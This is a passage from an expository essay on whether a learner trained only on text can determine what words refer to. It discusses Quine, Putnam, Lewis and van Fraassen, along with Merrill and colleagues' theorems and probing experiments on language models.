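3. A and B agree about all of those sentences, so she could translate the physicist as believing A or as believing B.
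4. Showing him a new experiment wouldn't help, because the theories predict the same results. Asking him which theory he holds wouldn't help either, because he would reply in his own language and each manual would translate the reply in its own way.

Quine admits that one of the translations might be much simpler, in which case the linguist would choose it. He needs only the possibility that two are about equally good. He also admits that the conclusion applies only as widely as the first premise does. Someone who thinks observation leaves open only the most abstract parts of physics need accept indeterminacy only for talk about those parts. Quine himself thought observation also leaves open ordinary facts about ordinary bodies.

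The second step is the weak point. As the encyclopedia entry points out, a good translation must preserve both the links between sentences and observations and the links among sentences, which make a person who accepts one sentence more likely to accept another. Theories that agree about every observation might still connect their sentences differently, and the physicist's reasoning could then reveal which theory he holds. Nobody has produced two complete manuals that preserve both kinds of link and still disagree. Quine acknowledged the lack of examples, and explained that making a second manual for a known language would require redoing the entire translation. *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* argues that indeterminacy comes in degrees and that the degree is probably not very high.

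The philosopher Gilbert Harman gave an example from mathematics. John von Neumann defined each natural number as the set of all smaller ones, so 5 is {0, 1, 2, 3, 4}. Ernst Zermelo defined each number after 0 as the set containing only the number before it, so 5 is {4}. Both definitions give all of ordinary arithmetic, but "3 is a member of 5" is true under von Neumann's and false under Zermelo's. Harman and Quine both recognised, however, that the sentence is nonsense until somebody decides to treat numbers as sets. The example therefore doesn't show that two translations could disagree about a sentence that people already understood.

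### Why Quine thought there was nothing to discover

Quine says that for a typical analytical hypothesis there is not even "an objective matter to be right or wrong about". A linguist who can't choose between two translation manuals is therefore unlike the stranger who can't tell which twin in the photograph is Anna, because the stranger is ignorant of a fact. Quine didn't expect brain science to find such a fact for the linguist. He thought that real differences between mental states have physical differences behind them, but that not every distinction people can put into words is a real difference.

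George (2014), in *Quine's Indeterminacy*, explains how Quine gets from the rival manuals to this conclusion. Quine holds that to say a foreigner's word refers to rabbits is just to say that a good manual pairs it with our word "rabbit". If another equally good manual pairs it with "rabbit stage", no further question remains about what the word *really* refers to. Most people instead imagine reference as something like fatherhood, where a man either is or isn't a child's father even if nobody can find out. If reference were like that, several equally good manuals would show only that the evidence was incomplete.

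George adds that Quine assumes this view of reference more than he argues for it. The second half of the thesis is therefore only as strong as that assumption. Mandelkern and Linzen's treatment of "Peano" relies on a different view, that a word's history helps fix what it refers to. If that is right, people's dealings with rabbits might be the sort of fact that Quine says is missing. Kemp says Quine never seriously considered adding causal constraints of this kind to his notion of reference.

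Quine's argument also applies to speakers of our own language. When a neighbour says "rabbit", we translate it as "rabbit" without noticing that we have translated anything. This works very well, but a perverse linguist could reinterpret the neighbour's English using a proxy function and still fit everything she says. The neighbour could do the same to our English. This can seem to imply that none of us knows what our own words refer to.

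Quine denied this. He said it is trivially true that "rabbit" in his own language refers to rabbits. George explains that we can raise a serious question about what a word refers to only by treating it as part of a language to be translated. To ask that question, we must use other words and take them at face value, so we can't treat every word as foreign at once.

### Searle and Chomsky

John Searle objected in 1987 that he knew from his own case that he meant rabbits and not undetached rabbit parts. If behaviour could not reveal the difference, he thought, there must be more to meaning than behaviour, and Quine had refuted his own starting point. Dagfinn Føllesdal replied in 1990 that Quine relied on behaviour because language is public, and that this did not require him to deny that people have inner states. Quine opens *Word and Object* with the same idea, that people can learn a language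 only from evidence that others can also observe. A private difference that never affected this evidence could not be part of what children learn when they learn the word.

Quine and Searle agree that Searle means rabbits when he says "rabbit". They disagree about whether knowing this means knowing a fact that rules out every rival interpretation. Searle can't settle this by saying "I mean rabbits, not their parts", because a translator could reinterpret that sentence too. But this only shows that he can't prove to other people which he means. The conclusion that there is nothing for him to know also requires that facts about meaning always be public, which Searle does not accept.

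In the late 1960s, Noam Chomsky objected that Quine had drawn a radical conclusion from an ordinary feature of science. Every interesting theory goes beyond its evidence. Physicists don't infer from this that there are no facts about electrons, so Chomsky saw no reason for linguists to infer that there are none about meaning. Quine answered in the 1970 article that the indeterminacy of translation is *additional* to the uncertainty of physics. Suppose we have adopted theory A as our own account of the world. That settles what we say about electrons, including the ones in a foreign physicist's brain, but we can still translate him as believing either A or a rival theory B.

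This reply works only if a complete physical account of the man would leave his beliefs open, which Chomsky's side would dispute. M. G. Yoes discusses a related complaint. Quine had helped persuade philosophers that science can use theoretical terms without reducing them to observations, so it is odd that he would not let "meaning" be such a term. The complaint seems fair, since Quine gives no good reason to rule out a theory of meaning in advance. Still, anyone who uses the comparison with electrons needs an actual theory in which meanings explain something and a word that meant rabbit stages would behave differently from one that meant rabbits.

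### Predication and proxies

In 1975, Gareth Evans argued that a theory of meaning should explain how speakers understand new combinations of words, and that this would rule out Quine's alternative translations. Suppose people accept "White gavagai" when they see a white rabbit and reject it when they see a brown rabbit with a white tail. If "gavagai" were true of undetached rabbit parts and "white" were true of white things, they should accept the sentence in both cases, because the tail is a white rabbit part. The linguist could say that "white" means "part of a white animal", but then she needs a different account of the word when people talk about white huts or stones. Evans made a similar point about identity. He thought that an expression should be translated as "is the same as" because of its connections with the predicates of the language, so the linguist can't adjust its translation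 as freely as Quine supposed.

This is a good objection to interpreting "gavagai" as rabbit parts, a suggestion Quine didn't work out in detail. It doesn't apply to proxy functions, because they adjust every predicate by the same rule. A proxy is in the new extension of both "white" and "gavagai" exactly when the original object is a white rabbit, so neither the brown rabbit nor the huts cause a problem. Someone who shares Evans's aims can still object that the rule for "white" requires us to find the white object first and then move to its proxy. The second step explains nothing about when people use the word. That makes the ordinary interpretation a better explanation, but Quine and Chomsky already disagreed about whether being a better explanation also makes an interpretation true.

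In *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, Reynolds (1994) argues against the proxy argument that the new translations don't fit Quine's evidence as well as the old ones. Let f send London to Mount Everest, Everest to the Moon, and the Moon to London. "London is foggy" then becomes "f(London) is such that its f-inverse is foggy", where the f-inverse of a thing is whatever f sends to it. Suppose Reynolds receives convincing but misleading evidence that Everest never existed. On a foggy day he would still accept "London is foggy", but he would reject the new sentence because he would think "f(London)" referred to nothing. He would therefore accept the two sentences under different stimulations. The sentences also support different inferences, since he would conclude that something is f(London) only from the new one.

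Reynolds considers several repairs. Using numbers as proxies would avoid the worry that a mountain might not exist, but Quine held that experience could in principle lead us to revise even mathematics. Another repair is to say that London's proxy is Everest if Everest exists, and that London is its own proxy otherwise. This might solve the problem with stimulations, but the extra inferences would remain.

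Reynolds acknowledges, though, that similar mismatches would arise if f sent every object to itself, so that no word changed its reference. The mismatches seem to come from the translation's long-winded wording, not from what the words refer to. Reynolds answers that Quine treated evidence about reference as evidence about the translation of sentences, so Quine can't easily separate the two. This shows that, by Quine's own standards, his proof is less trivial than he claimed. But it doesn't identify any evidence that "London" refers to London and not to Everest. It doesn't help a text-only learner either, since the learner's text contains "London is foggy" on both interpretations and never the awkward translation.

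George finds a difficulty at a much earlier stage, in the notion of assent. Repeating people's remarks back to them helps the linguist find the word for yes, but it doesn't explain what makes a noise or gesture an act of assent. Quine can't define assent as inner agreement, because the evidence has to be public, or by the muscle fibres involved, because those differ between people and a Martian might have none. The remaining option is to count a response as assent if a correct manual translates it as "yes". This is circular, because Quine defines a correct manual as one that preserves stimulus meanings, and he defines stimulus meanings in terms of assent. Quine later said only that a good manual makes for smooth conversation, which George considers too vague to support an argument that there must always be more than one good manual. The argument about text-only learners avoids this difficulty,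 because anyone can count strings of words without deciding which of them means yes.

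## Can more true sentences pin down what words refer to?

Adding more true sentences does not solve the problem raised by Quine's proxy functions. Everything true about cats, mats, milk and mice fits fewer interpretations than a few sentences about cats do, but always more than one. The mathematician Max Newman found the reason in 1928, while criticising a theory about physics.

### Structure without content

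Bertrand Russell argued in *The Analysis of Matter* that we know only the structure of the unperceived world. When we hear notes of different pitch, we can infer that their causes form a series, but not what those causes are like. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, compares this knowledge to what a blind man could be told about a picture.

Two systems have the same structure if we can match their members one-to-one so that things in the first are related exactly when their partners in the second are. Newman's example is a map of acquaintances, with a dot for each person in a group and a line joining the dots of any two people who know each other. The map has the same structure as the group, although being joined by a line is a different relation from knowing someone.

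Suppose we know only that *some* relation gives the world a certain structure, say that of four dots with one joined to each of the other three. Four spoons in a drawer also have this structure if we pair each spoon with a dot and count two spoons as related when their dots are joined. The same is true of any four things, so we have learned only that the world contains four things. In general, a collection can have any structure that its number of members allows.

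Russell might have answered that the relation must be real and not just a list of pairs. Newman replied by naming the four things a, α, β and γ. The first is related to each of the others by "having names from different alphabets", which is trivial but more than a list. To exclude it, Russell would have to say that some relations are more important than others, even though he claimed to know nothing about them except which things they connect. Importance would then be a basic quality of the world, which Newman thought absurd. Newman concluded that we must know at least one relation directly, such as being close together in space and time. Commentators usually read Russell's letter to Newman of 24 April 1928 as a concession, though Landini argues in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy* (2017) that a crucial "not" is missing from it.

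The objection applies to the octopus that has learned from the cable how the colour words are ordered. If he knows only that some relations or other order the words' referents this way, he knows little more than how many referents there are. Once A has shown him a few examples, the same ordering becomes very informative, because he knows which relations it involves.

### Three animals

In the 1970s, the philosopher Hilary Putnam developed a similar argument about language. Button (2013), in *The Limits of Realism*, illustrates one version with three individuals, Ajax, Betty and Chad. Only Ajax and Betty are cats. We add that Chad is a dog who chases Ajax, and that there is no other chasing. The language has three names and two predicates, "is a cat" and "chases".

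Call the ordinary interpretation I. Now take a permutation, π, which sends Ajax to Betty, Betty to Chad, and Chad to Ajax. In a second interpretation, J, each name refers to whatever π assigns to its old bearer, and the predicates move in the same way:

| Expression | Under I | Under J |
|---|---|---|
| "Ajax" | Ajax | Betty |
| "Betty" | Betty | Chad |
| "Chad" | Chad | Ajax |
| "is a cat" | Ajax, Betty | Betty, Chad |
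| "chases" | Chad, then Ajax | Ajax, then Betty |

Under J, "Chad" refers to Ajax and "Ajax" refers to Betty. The new extension of "chases" includes the pair (Ajax, Betty), so "Chad chases Ajax" is still true. "Chad is a cat" is still false, because Ajax isn't in the new extension of "is a cat".

The same holds for every sentence of the language:

1. π never sends two things to the same thing. So x has a predicate under I exactly when π(x) has it under J, and likewise for pairs. Every sentence made of one predicate and some names therefore keeps its truth value.
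2. The truth value of a sentence built with "not", "and", "or" or "if" depends only on the truth values of its parts, so it stays the same too.
3. If some x makes "something chases Ajax" true under I, then π(x) makes it true under J. Every thing is π of something, so J offers no extra candidates. The same reasoning covers "everything".

This is Quine's device again, with proxies drawn from the same three animals. If the names must refer to different animals, there are 6 ways to assign them. There are also 8 possible extensions for "is a cat" and 512 for "chases", which makes 24,576 interpretations. Twelve facts, about which of the three are cats and which chase which (themselves included), reduce these to 6, and no other truth that the language can express rules out any of those 6.

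Pointing rules out interpretations much faster than adding true sentences does. If somebody shows us which animal is Ajax, 2 interpretations remain, and a second introduction leaves 1. Pointing is effective because a rival interpretation has to change what several words refer to together. If we borrow only J's reading of "is a cat" and keep the ordinary names, "Chad is a cat" becomes true. Abbott and Hauser (1995), in *Realism, model theory, and linguistic semantics*, similarly doubt that anyone could construct one of Putnam's examples by changing the reference of a single word.

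### Cats and cherries

The proof so far concerns truth values in the world as it is, not truth conditions. Putnam's 1981 book *Reason, Truth and History* therefore extends the method to every possible world, meaning every way things might have been. His example, which Abbott and Hauser retell, is "A cat is on a mat". The two nouns change their reference according to the circumstances:

| Circumstances | "cat" refers to | "mat" refers to | "A cat is on a mat" |
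|---|---|---|---|
| A cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree | cherries | trees | true |
| A cat is on a mat and no cherry is on a tree | cats | mats | true |
| No cat is on a mat | cherries | quarks | false, since no cherry is on a quark |

The sentence is true in exactly the worlds where we would ordinarily call it true. In our world some cats are on mats and some cherries are on trees, so under this interpretation "cat" refers to cherries.

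The table covers only one sentence. "A cat is asleep" would be false unless we also reinterpreted "asleep". In general, we choose a permutation for each possible world and apply it to the whole vocabulary there, so that the three-step proof works in every world.

Button reports an objection from Vann McGee. When we ask what would have happened if Ajax had been born in Peru, we are still asking about Ajax, so his name should refer to the same individual in every world where that individual exists. If each world had its own permutation, the name would refer to different things in different worlds. Using the same permutation in every world doesn't work either, because some worlds contain Ajax but not Betty. McGee's requirement excludes many rival interpretations, but apparently not those that swap two things which exist in exactly the same worlds, as numbers perhaps do. The requirement also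 applies only to interpretations and adds nothing to the text.

### Letting the whole theory choose

*Putnam's Paradox* (Lewis, 1984) starts with a case where descriptions fix reference quite well. A detective decides to call whoever committed certain murders "Jack the Ripper". If one man committed them, the name refers to him. The detective could also introduce two names at once, "Jack the Ripper" and "Jill the Slasher", for a couple who committed the murders together. Both cases rely on older words, such as "murder", that already refer to something.

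*Global descriptivism* applies this method to the entire vocabulary at once, so no words have their reference fixed in advance. The correct interpretation is whichever one makes the total theory true. If several interpretations do, reference is indeterminate among them.

But this makes it far too easy for a theory to be true. Suppose people who live with our three animals believe that exactly one of them is a cat. We would say they have miscounted. A global descriptivist, however, must let their word "cat" refer to some group with one member, such as Chad alone, which makes their belief true. Almost any consistent theory is true in this way, provided the world contains enough things.

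Putnam (1977), in *Realism and Reason*, applied the argument to an ideal theory, which is consistent, predicts every observation correctly and has every other virtue except perhaps truth. Logic guarantees that such a theory has a model, a collection of objects and relations in which all its sentences hold. If the model and the world have the same number of members, we can pair them off and copy the model's relations onto the world, much as we did with the spoons. The theory is then true of the world under this interpretation, so it is hard to see how it could have been false. Lewis notes that Newman had anticipated this argument.

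Putnam used the argument not to show that "cat" might refer to cherries, but to attack metaphysical realism, the view that the world is so independent of us that even an ideal theory could be false. Lewis thought an ideal theory obviously could be false, so he rejected global descriptivism instead, concluding that something besides the truth of our sentences must constrain what our words refer to.

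A text-only learner is in much the same position as someone trying to apply global descriptivism. It can work out "oud" from "lute" and "strings", as the detective could, but it started reading without knowing what any words referred to. At best, it can look for an interpretation on which most of the text comes out true. Even that requires some guesswork, because the text includes novels, lies and mistakes. The learner can also use the probabilities of sentences, but these don't change when we permute the referents.

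Global descriptivism is a theory of what makes words refer to things, though, while the learner has to work out what they refer to. Even if something else fixes the reference of English words, as Lewis thinks, that doesn't help the learner unless the learner also has access to it.

### "Just more theory"

The most obvious proposal is that causation fixes what words refer to, since cats prompt people to say "cat" and cherries generally don't. Putnam replied that the reference of "causes" needs explaining as much as the reference of "cat". Any constraint a philosopher proposes has to be stated in sentences. Those sentences are just more theory, and a permutation will keep them true along with the rest of the theory.

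We can add to the three animals the calls of "Ajax!" that people make when they see Ajax, and a predicate, "prompts", for the relation between him and the calls. If J leaves the calls unchanged, "Ajax prompts the calls" is still true, because under J "Ajax" refers to Betty and "prompts" applies to Betty and the calls.

Lewis answers that an interpretation has to *obey* the constraint, not just make a statement of it true. The constraint was that a name refers to whatever prompts people to use it. J makes the sentence about prompting true but breaks the constraint, because under J "Ajax" refers to Betty, and Betty doesn't prompt people to use that name.

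An opponent can ask how the words in Lewis's answer got *their* reference. Iseda's class handout *Putnam's model theoretic argument* (1997) gives Michael Devitt's reply that "causally related" refers to causal relations because it is causally related to them. The opponent can ask the same question about this reply and get the same answer. Iseda thinks each side assumes what it needs to prove. Lewis admits that the defender can't win by these rules, but adds that "truth is one thing, winning disputations is another." The defender's account may still be correct, in which case the words used to state it refer in the way it describes.

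Lewis also explains why Putnam's reply is tempting. We like to think that words mean what they do because we decided they should. If so, a constraint on reference would hold only because we had adopted it, and adopting it would add something to what we say or think. Lewis rejects this assumption and holds that what we say and think determines neither what we refer to nor how reference is determined.

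His distinction seems right, but it helps explain what makes a word refer more than how a learner could identify what it refers to. Suppose a text-only learner receives a full written history of the word "cat", including who first used it and which animal was in the room. The word may well refer to cats because of those events, but the learner receives only more strings, and it can reinterpret "animal", "room" and "used" along with the rest. So for this learner, Putnam is right that the account of the constraint is just more theory.

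### Causes and natural kinds

A causal constraint would exclude many rival interpretations. A permutation might make "cat" refer to a jumble of molecules scattered through space and time, but nobody learned the word by interacting with that jumble. Button points out two limits. If numbers exist but have no effects, a permutation that shuffles only the numbers doesn't violate the constraint. It is also hard to say which causal connections count. Light bouncing off the front of a cat helps cause us to say "cat", but the word doesn't refer to the light or to the front of the cat.

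Lewis thought causal theories often gave the right answer, but he preferred to put causes into the descriptions, so that "beech tree" refers to whatever causes, in a certain way, my uses of "beech tree". He acknowledged that such a description is an ordinary piece of theory, so it can't answer Putnam's argument. He therefore looked for a constraint in the things referred to, and adapted one from G. H. Merrill.

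Lewis proposes that some things and classes are more *eligible* as referents because their boundaries follow real similarities and differences in nature. The silver things are a more eligible class than the metal things, followed by the green things and then the grue things. Nelson Goodman coined "grue" for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Lewis's example of a poor but possible referent is an object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in a sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe.

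The most eligible properties are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge. Other properties are less eligible the longer the chain of definitions needed to reach them from the fundamental ones. The chain for cats is long, but far shorter than the chain for a random class would be. The correct interpretation best balances choosing eligible referents with making the total theory true. Our three-animal community can therefore be wrong about the number of cats, because an interpretation that made them right might need a class that is too ineligible.

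This is very close to the reply that Newman had considered on Russell's behalf. Newman thought it absurd to say that the world itself privileges some classifications. Lewis accepts that it does, because he thinks we couldn't otherwise get things wrong. Putnam called the idea "spooky" and "medieval-sounding". Button objects more specifically that nothing guarantees that one interpretation is the most eligible, and that it isn't clear what determines how eligible a property is. Lewis concedes in a footnote that rabbit stages and undetached rabbit parts seem hardly less eligible than rabbits, so eligibility is much better at ruling out wild permutations than at ruling out Quine's original examples.

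### Could a learner bet on natural kinds?

Lewis presents eligibility as part of what makes an interpretation correct, whether or not anyone can use it to find that interpretation. A learner could also use eligibility as a prior, starting from the assumption that words probably refer to things with short definitions.

Suppose each extra bit in the description of an interpretation halves its prior probability. Specifying an arbitrary permutation of 1,000 objects takes about 8,500 bits, so a rival interpretation based on one would have a negligible prior probability. Quine's suggestion that a word for a body be taken to refer to the rest of the universe instead requires far fewer bits, because a single short rule covers every object. If the rule takes 20 bits, this rival is still about a million times less probable than the ordinary interpretation, and the learner could reasonably ignore it.

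The result depends on how the learner measures length. If it counts the words in written definitions, every permutation gets the same score, because a definition of "cat" that ends in "mass" and "charge" is the same string whatever those words refer to. The prior can favour cats over scattered molecules only if the learner has an internal code whose basic elements already stand for natural properties. Text can't supply that code, just as it couldn't supply a prior about the weather and the shop.

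Even with such a code, a preference for natural referents can mislead. Rain can probably be defined in terms of physics in fewer steps than a shopkeeper's opening hours can, so the learner would decide in both towns that "dax" means a wet day, which is wrong in one of them.

A learner that prefers more natural meanings would do no better than chance if the candidate meanings were equally natural. Suppose a town in each hemisphere records the wind every evening. In the first town, "blick" means a north wind and "dax" a south wind. In the second, the meanings are reversed, and so is the weather pattern, which makes the two sets of records statistically identical. North winds are no more natural than south winds, so the learner has to guess which one "blick" means.

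### Why our own words seem safe

Van Fraassen (1997), in *Putnam's Paradox*, an article with the same title as Lewis's, argues that even if true sentences can't fix reference, we can talk about cats without Lewis's natural classes or anything equally ambitious. Putnam tells us to pick a model and map its members onto the pieces of the world, but the fact that such mappings exist doesn't mean we can pick one. For example, there are infinitely many ways to assign coordinates to a perfectly symmetrical sphere, but nobody can choose a point to be its north pole, because nothing distinguishes any point from the others.

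Van Fraassen turns this into a dilemma about our own language. If we can't describe the things in the world, we can't identify any mapping from our words to them, including Putnam's. If we can describe them, we can also say which mappings are wrong. A mapping that assigns cherries to "cat" is wrong because "cat" denotes cats.

He calls "'cat' denotes cats" a *pragmatic tautology*. It might have been false, since English could have developed so that "cat" denoted bats. But I can't coherently deny it while using "cat" as a word of my own. So it makes no sense for me to worry, in my own language, that some cats are not in the extension of "cat".

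Frisch (1999), in *Van Fraassen's Dissolution of Putnam's Model-Theoretic Argument*, argues that this reply fails as it stands but suggests the form a successful one might take. Cheng and Read (2026), in *The Hole Argument and Putnam's Paradox*, are more favourable. They compare it with a reply to a puzzle in general relativity, where two models can differ inside some region of space-time and still agree about everything observable. The reply to that puzzle is that it cannot be formulated in the language of the theory. Cheng and Read find van Fraassen's reply the more persuasive of the two because Putnam's paradox is more general. This may matter because a physicist can leave the language of one theory and describe the two models in another, but nobody can step outside all language to compare it with the world.

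Van Fraassen himself says that this reply doesn't help anthropologists who have only recordings of an unknown language. They can't say "that word denotes cats, of course", because it isn't their word. He thinks it obvious that they could never arrive at a unique translation.

His example of Piet, a Dutch speaker studying English, shows how little someone can learn from the tautology. Piet asks in Dutch whether "cat" is a word for *katten*, a real question that he has to investigate. Translated into English, the question becomes "Is 'cat' a word for cats?" Piet may know enough English to see that the answer must be yes and still not know what "cat" refers to. A text-only model could learn to give the same answer from the way English speakers use quotation marks.

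Such a model doesn't fit neatly into either of van Fraassen's cases. Like the anthropologists, it has only recorded language to work from. But they could at least form guesses in their own language, and Piet has Dutch, while the model has no other language. If English counts as its own, van Fraassen's reply would apply to its words as well as ours, but he gives no test for whether a speaker is using a language or only reproducing it.

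## Which relations of meaning can be learned from text?

A learner that can't find out what its words refer to may still learn how their meanings are related. Harnad's reader with only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary could notice that two entries have the same definition, and so probably the same meaning, without knowing what either stands for. In 2021, Merrill and colleagues studied how much can be learned this way. They worked mainly with programming languages, where an expression like "2+2" has a definite value, and proved one theorem showing that such learning can succeed and another showing that it can fail.

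### Asking which expressions are equal

Programmers expect the tests in their code to pass, such as a check that x equals 3 at a certain point, so a large collection of code contains a good deal of information about which expressions have the same value. English sentences can also indicate that two expressions refer to the same thing, as in "This cat is the cat that Mary owns".

It is hard to say how much a learner would get from such statements, so Merrill and colleagues give it a stronger resource, an *assertion oracle*. The oracle takes two expressions and a context (the text before and after them) and returns 1 if the expressions have the same value in that context and 0 if they don't. The learner can query it about any expressions. Ordinary text would supply at most some of these answers, so a task that is impossible with the oracle should also be impossible with the assertions found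 in text.

To *emulate* a language, the learner needs two programs. The first, μ, turns each expression into a representation and may consult the oracle a finite number of times. The second, δ, receives two representations and a context κ but can't consult the oracle. The programs succeed if

e and e′ have the same value in κ if and only if δ(μ(e), μ(e′) | κ) = 1.

The same two programs have to work for every language in some class, because the learner doesn't know in advance which language it will encounter. Merrill and colleagues think of μ as a trained language model and δ as a way of recovering meaning from the model's representations.

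Their first theorem is that emulation is possible for all *strongly transparent* languages, in which an expression has the same value wherever it can occur. Simple arithmetic is strongly transparent, but a language with variables is not, because the value of "x+6" depends on the value assigned to x earlier in the program. English has the same problem with words like "it".

In the proof, μ goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and queries the oracle on whether each one has the same value as the given expression. It returns the position of the first match. Suppose the only symbols are "+", "1", "2", "3" and "4", in that order, and the empty string has position 0. For "2+2", the first match is "4", so μ returns 5. It also returns 5 for "3+1". Nothing earlier matches "4+4", so μ returns that string's own position, 135. Every search ends, because every expression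 matches itself. δ then only has to check whether two positions are the same.

Merrill and colleagues describe μ's output as isomorphic to the value under equality, so it shows which expressions agree in value but not what the value is. We can't tell from the 5 that the value is four. Suppose another community uses the same symbols for debts, so that "4" means owing four pounds. "2+2" still has the same value as "4", so the oracle gives the same answers and μ still returns 5. Merrill and colleagues also accept that if meaning is a matter of identifying objects in the world, a system without grounding can't learn it.

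An appendix extends the theorem to other relations, such as entailment. Entailment can hold in only one direction, so instead of a single number, μ builds a table of how the expression relates to itself and to every earlier string, in both directions. Given two expressions, δ looks up the answer in the table of whichever comes later. These tables grow exponentially with the length of the expression, so the proof shows what is possible in principle, not a practical method.

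### A hidden number

The second theorem is about a class of languages that Merrill and colleagues call LEQ. The class contains one language for each whole number m, and one for which m is infinite. Every program defines a function, leq(), that checks whether a number n written in the program is less than M. The program then prints either leq() or True. M stands for m, whose value the text never gives. Because n differs from program to program, leq() can be true in one context and false in another.

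Suppose m is infinite, so that leq() is always true. Whenever μ queries whether leq() has the same value as True, the answer is yes. μ must eventually stop. If the largest n it has tried is 1,000,000, it would have received the same answers and produced the same representations had m been 1,000,001. Now suppose δ receives a program in which n is 2,000,000. leq() and True are equal if m is infinite and unequal if m is 1,000,001, but δ receives the same input in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them. If μ made more queries, the same problem would arise at a larger n.

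Merrill and colleagues compare m to a cryptographic key, since anyone who has it can work out every program easily. But the theorem is less about text than this comparison suggests. A person who could run the programs and watch the output would learn no more from each run than from one of the oracle's answers, and after any finite number of runs still couldn't distinguish a very large m from infinity. Grounded learners also face the difficulty of settling infinitely many cases from finitely many observations.

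The definition of emulation also allows no mistakes. If n never exceeded a million, about 20 questions, each halving the remaining range, would be enough. Merrill and colleagues don't claim to have proved anything about natural language, but they expect it to be harder than code, partly because the truth of an English sentence can depend on things outside the text.

### Training models on small languages

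Unlike a learner that can put any question to an oracle, a language model has only the text it is given. In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) tested whether real training methods could achieve emulation. They generated about 819 million training sequences in a small logical language, each stating that two sentences have the same truth value. An example is "(T ∧ F) = (F ∨ F)", where T is true, F is false, ∧ is "and" and ∨ is "or". No sentence consisted of T or F alone, so no equation directly stated that something was true.

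They trained one model built like GPT-2, which predicts the next word, and one built like RoBERTa, which fills in missing words. They then froze each model and trained a *probe*, a small classifier that uses the model's representations to predict whether two new sentences have the same value. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. For comparison, they repeated everything with a second language that has the same grammar but isn't transparent, because a negation can reverse the meaning of T or F elsewhere in the sentence.

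| Model | Accuracy on the transparent language | Accuracy on the other language |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design | 98.8% | 79.9% |
| RoBERTa design | 50.1% | 49.5% |
| Untrained networks | about 50% | about 50% |

The RoBERTa design did better than the table suggests. When Wu and colleagues removed the probe and had the models fill in T or F themselves, it got 95.4 per cent right on the transparent language, against 97.0 per cent for the GPT-2 design. Its representations of that language evidently contained information about truth values that the simple probe couldn't find. On the other language, it stayed at chance.

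Quine's linguist had to work out which local expression meant "is the same as", and these models had to do something similar with "=". When the GPT-2 design was trained on true equations alone, its probe scored 50.5 per cent. Adding equations between each sentence and itself raised this to 92.7 per cent, and also adding a reversed copy of every equation raised it to 98.8. Adding only the reversed copies made no difference. So emulation can succeed without an oracle, but in this experiment it depended on statements that something is the same as itself, which people seldom write.

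Wu and colleagues also tested a case from English. Superman is Clark Kent, but "Lois Lane believes Superman is a hero" can be true while "Lois Lane believes Clark Kent is a hero" is false. Swapping two names for the same person can therefore change whether a sentence is true, but only in some contexts. They found no sign that GPT-2 or BERT, another early model, represented this difference, with probes scoring 50.4 and 51.0 per cent on the harder sentences. Both models are now very old and small, so the result is weak evidence about the systems of 2026.

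### What speakers leave unsaid

People don't usually write equations between sentences, so *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* looks for evidence of meaning in what they choose to say next. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every possible situation where the first is true.

A simple version of the argument uses speakers who say true things at random. Suppose John has no cats, one cat or two, with equal probability. A speaker who knows the number repeatedly picks from whichever of these are true: "John has no cats", "John has a cat" and "John has two cats". Stopping is always a further option, with the same chance as each true sentence. If John has two cats, there are three options, so

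P("two cats", then "a cat") = 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27,

and saying "two cats" twice has the same probability. But saying "a cat" twice has probability 13/108, more than three times that of "a cat" followed by "two cats", because a speaker who knows that John has only one cat can do the first and not the second. In general, x entails y exactly when such a speaker is as likely to say y after x as to repeat x. The probabilities of the texts therefore reveal that two cats entail a cat and not the reverse.

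Real speakers are choosier. The paper therefore models *Gricean* speakers (after Paul Grice), who prefer sentences that tell the listener more and cost less effort. After "I have two cats", such a speaker might say "One is orange" but would have no reason to add "I have a cat". For these speakers the test is

E(x, y) = log p(xy) − log p(x$) − log p(yy) + log p(y$),

where $ marks the end of the text. The first two terms measure how much more likely the speaker is to continue from x to y than to stop after x. The last two subtract the same quantity for someone who has just said y and says it again. A repetition tells the listener nothing, so it shows how rarely people say y when it is pure effort. If y is just as rare after x, then y added nothing to x, the score is 0 and x entails y. If y would be informative, speakers have more reason to say it and the score is generally higher.

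A later correction adds the exception that the score can also be near 0 when y almost contradicts x. In most situations where x is true, nobody would then say y, but y is very informative in the few where both are true. These two effects can cancel out.

The amount of text needed to apply the test by counting sentences grows exponentially with sentence length. The paper estimates that four-word sentences need about 10 billion training sentences, roughly what the developers of GPT-3 used, and that ten-word sentences need about 10¹⁷, some ten million times as many. A language model can estimate probabilities for sentences it has never seen, but training does little to make its estimate of p(yy) accurate, because people rarely say the same sentence twice in a row.

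The argument concerns what sentences conventionally mean, not the occasional meanings that Cheng and Cotterell study.

### The test works backwards

In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested the formula on real models. They used four general collections of human-labeled sentence pairs (RTE, MNLI, WaNLI and ANLI) and smaller sets on particular constructions. They took the probabilities from the smallest and largest versions of GPT-2, OPT, Vicuna and several kinds of Llama.

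They measured success by ROC-AUC, which doesn't require a cutoff for how close to 0 a score has to be. ROC-AUC is the percentage of the time that the test correctly ranks one entailed pair and one non-entailed pair drawn at random. A value of 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

The theory predicts lower scores for entailed pairs, but on the general collections these pairs tended to have higher scores. With its sign reversed, the test was far from perfect but generally beat both chance and a baseline that used only sentence length. Better language models gave better results. Pythia-12b's accuracy on three of the collections rose sharply after it had trained on about a billion words and word fragments. The reversal held for sentences with "all" and "some" and for passives, but sentences with "and" and "or" followed the original theory, and those with numbers mostly did too.

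To find out why, the researchers checked how often people write things that already follow from what they have just written. They took runs of six sentences from books, Wikipedia, news, reviews and online answers, and used two automatic classifiers and a manual check to decide whether the first five entailed the sixth. This happened in 0.24 per cent of cases on Wikipedia and 1.88 per cent in one collection of news. The researchers roughly calculated that Gricean speakers would do it less than once in 20,000 sentences.

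About 44 per cent of the examples were repetitions, as when a reviewer insisted that the fruit in a beer was a lemon and not an orange. Another 36 per cent were summaries or conclusions, as when a reviewer listed everything wrong with some oysters and then called them disappointing.

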